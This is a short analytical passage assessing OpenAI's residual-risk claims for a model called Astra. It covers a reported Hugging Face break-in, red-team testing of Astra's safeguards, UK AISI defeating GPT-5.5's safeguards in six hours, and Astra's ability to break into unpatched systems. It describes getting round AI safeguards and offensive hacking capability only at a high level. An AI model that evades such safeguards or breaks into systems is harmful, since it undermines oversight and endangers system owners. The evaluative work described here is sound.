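Claims about residual risk are the hardest to score because they often concern events that didn't happen. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had been switched on. It based this on retrospective tests that outsiders can't repeat. The evidence for Astra's own safeguards is better, because four private testing organisations looked for ways around them and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. By comparison, UK AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in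 six hours. But OpenAI set the criteria and reported the result, and the testers may have missed ways around Astra's safeguards.

Even an accurate capability rating can go out of date. OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the flaws that Astra found so that developers can fix them, and the systems in Zero Energy had no security updates from September 2026 or later. As developers fix more flaws, Astra may be able to break into fewer systems than it could at launch. A 2027 test that showed this would not mean that OpenAI's September rating was wrong.
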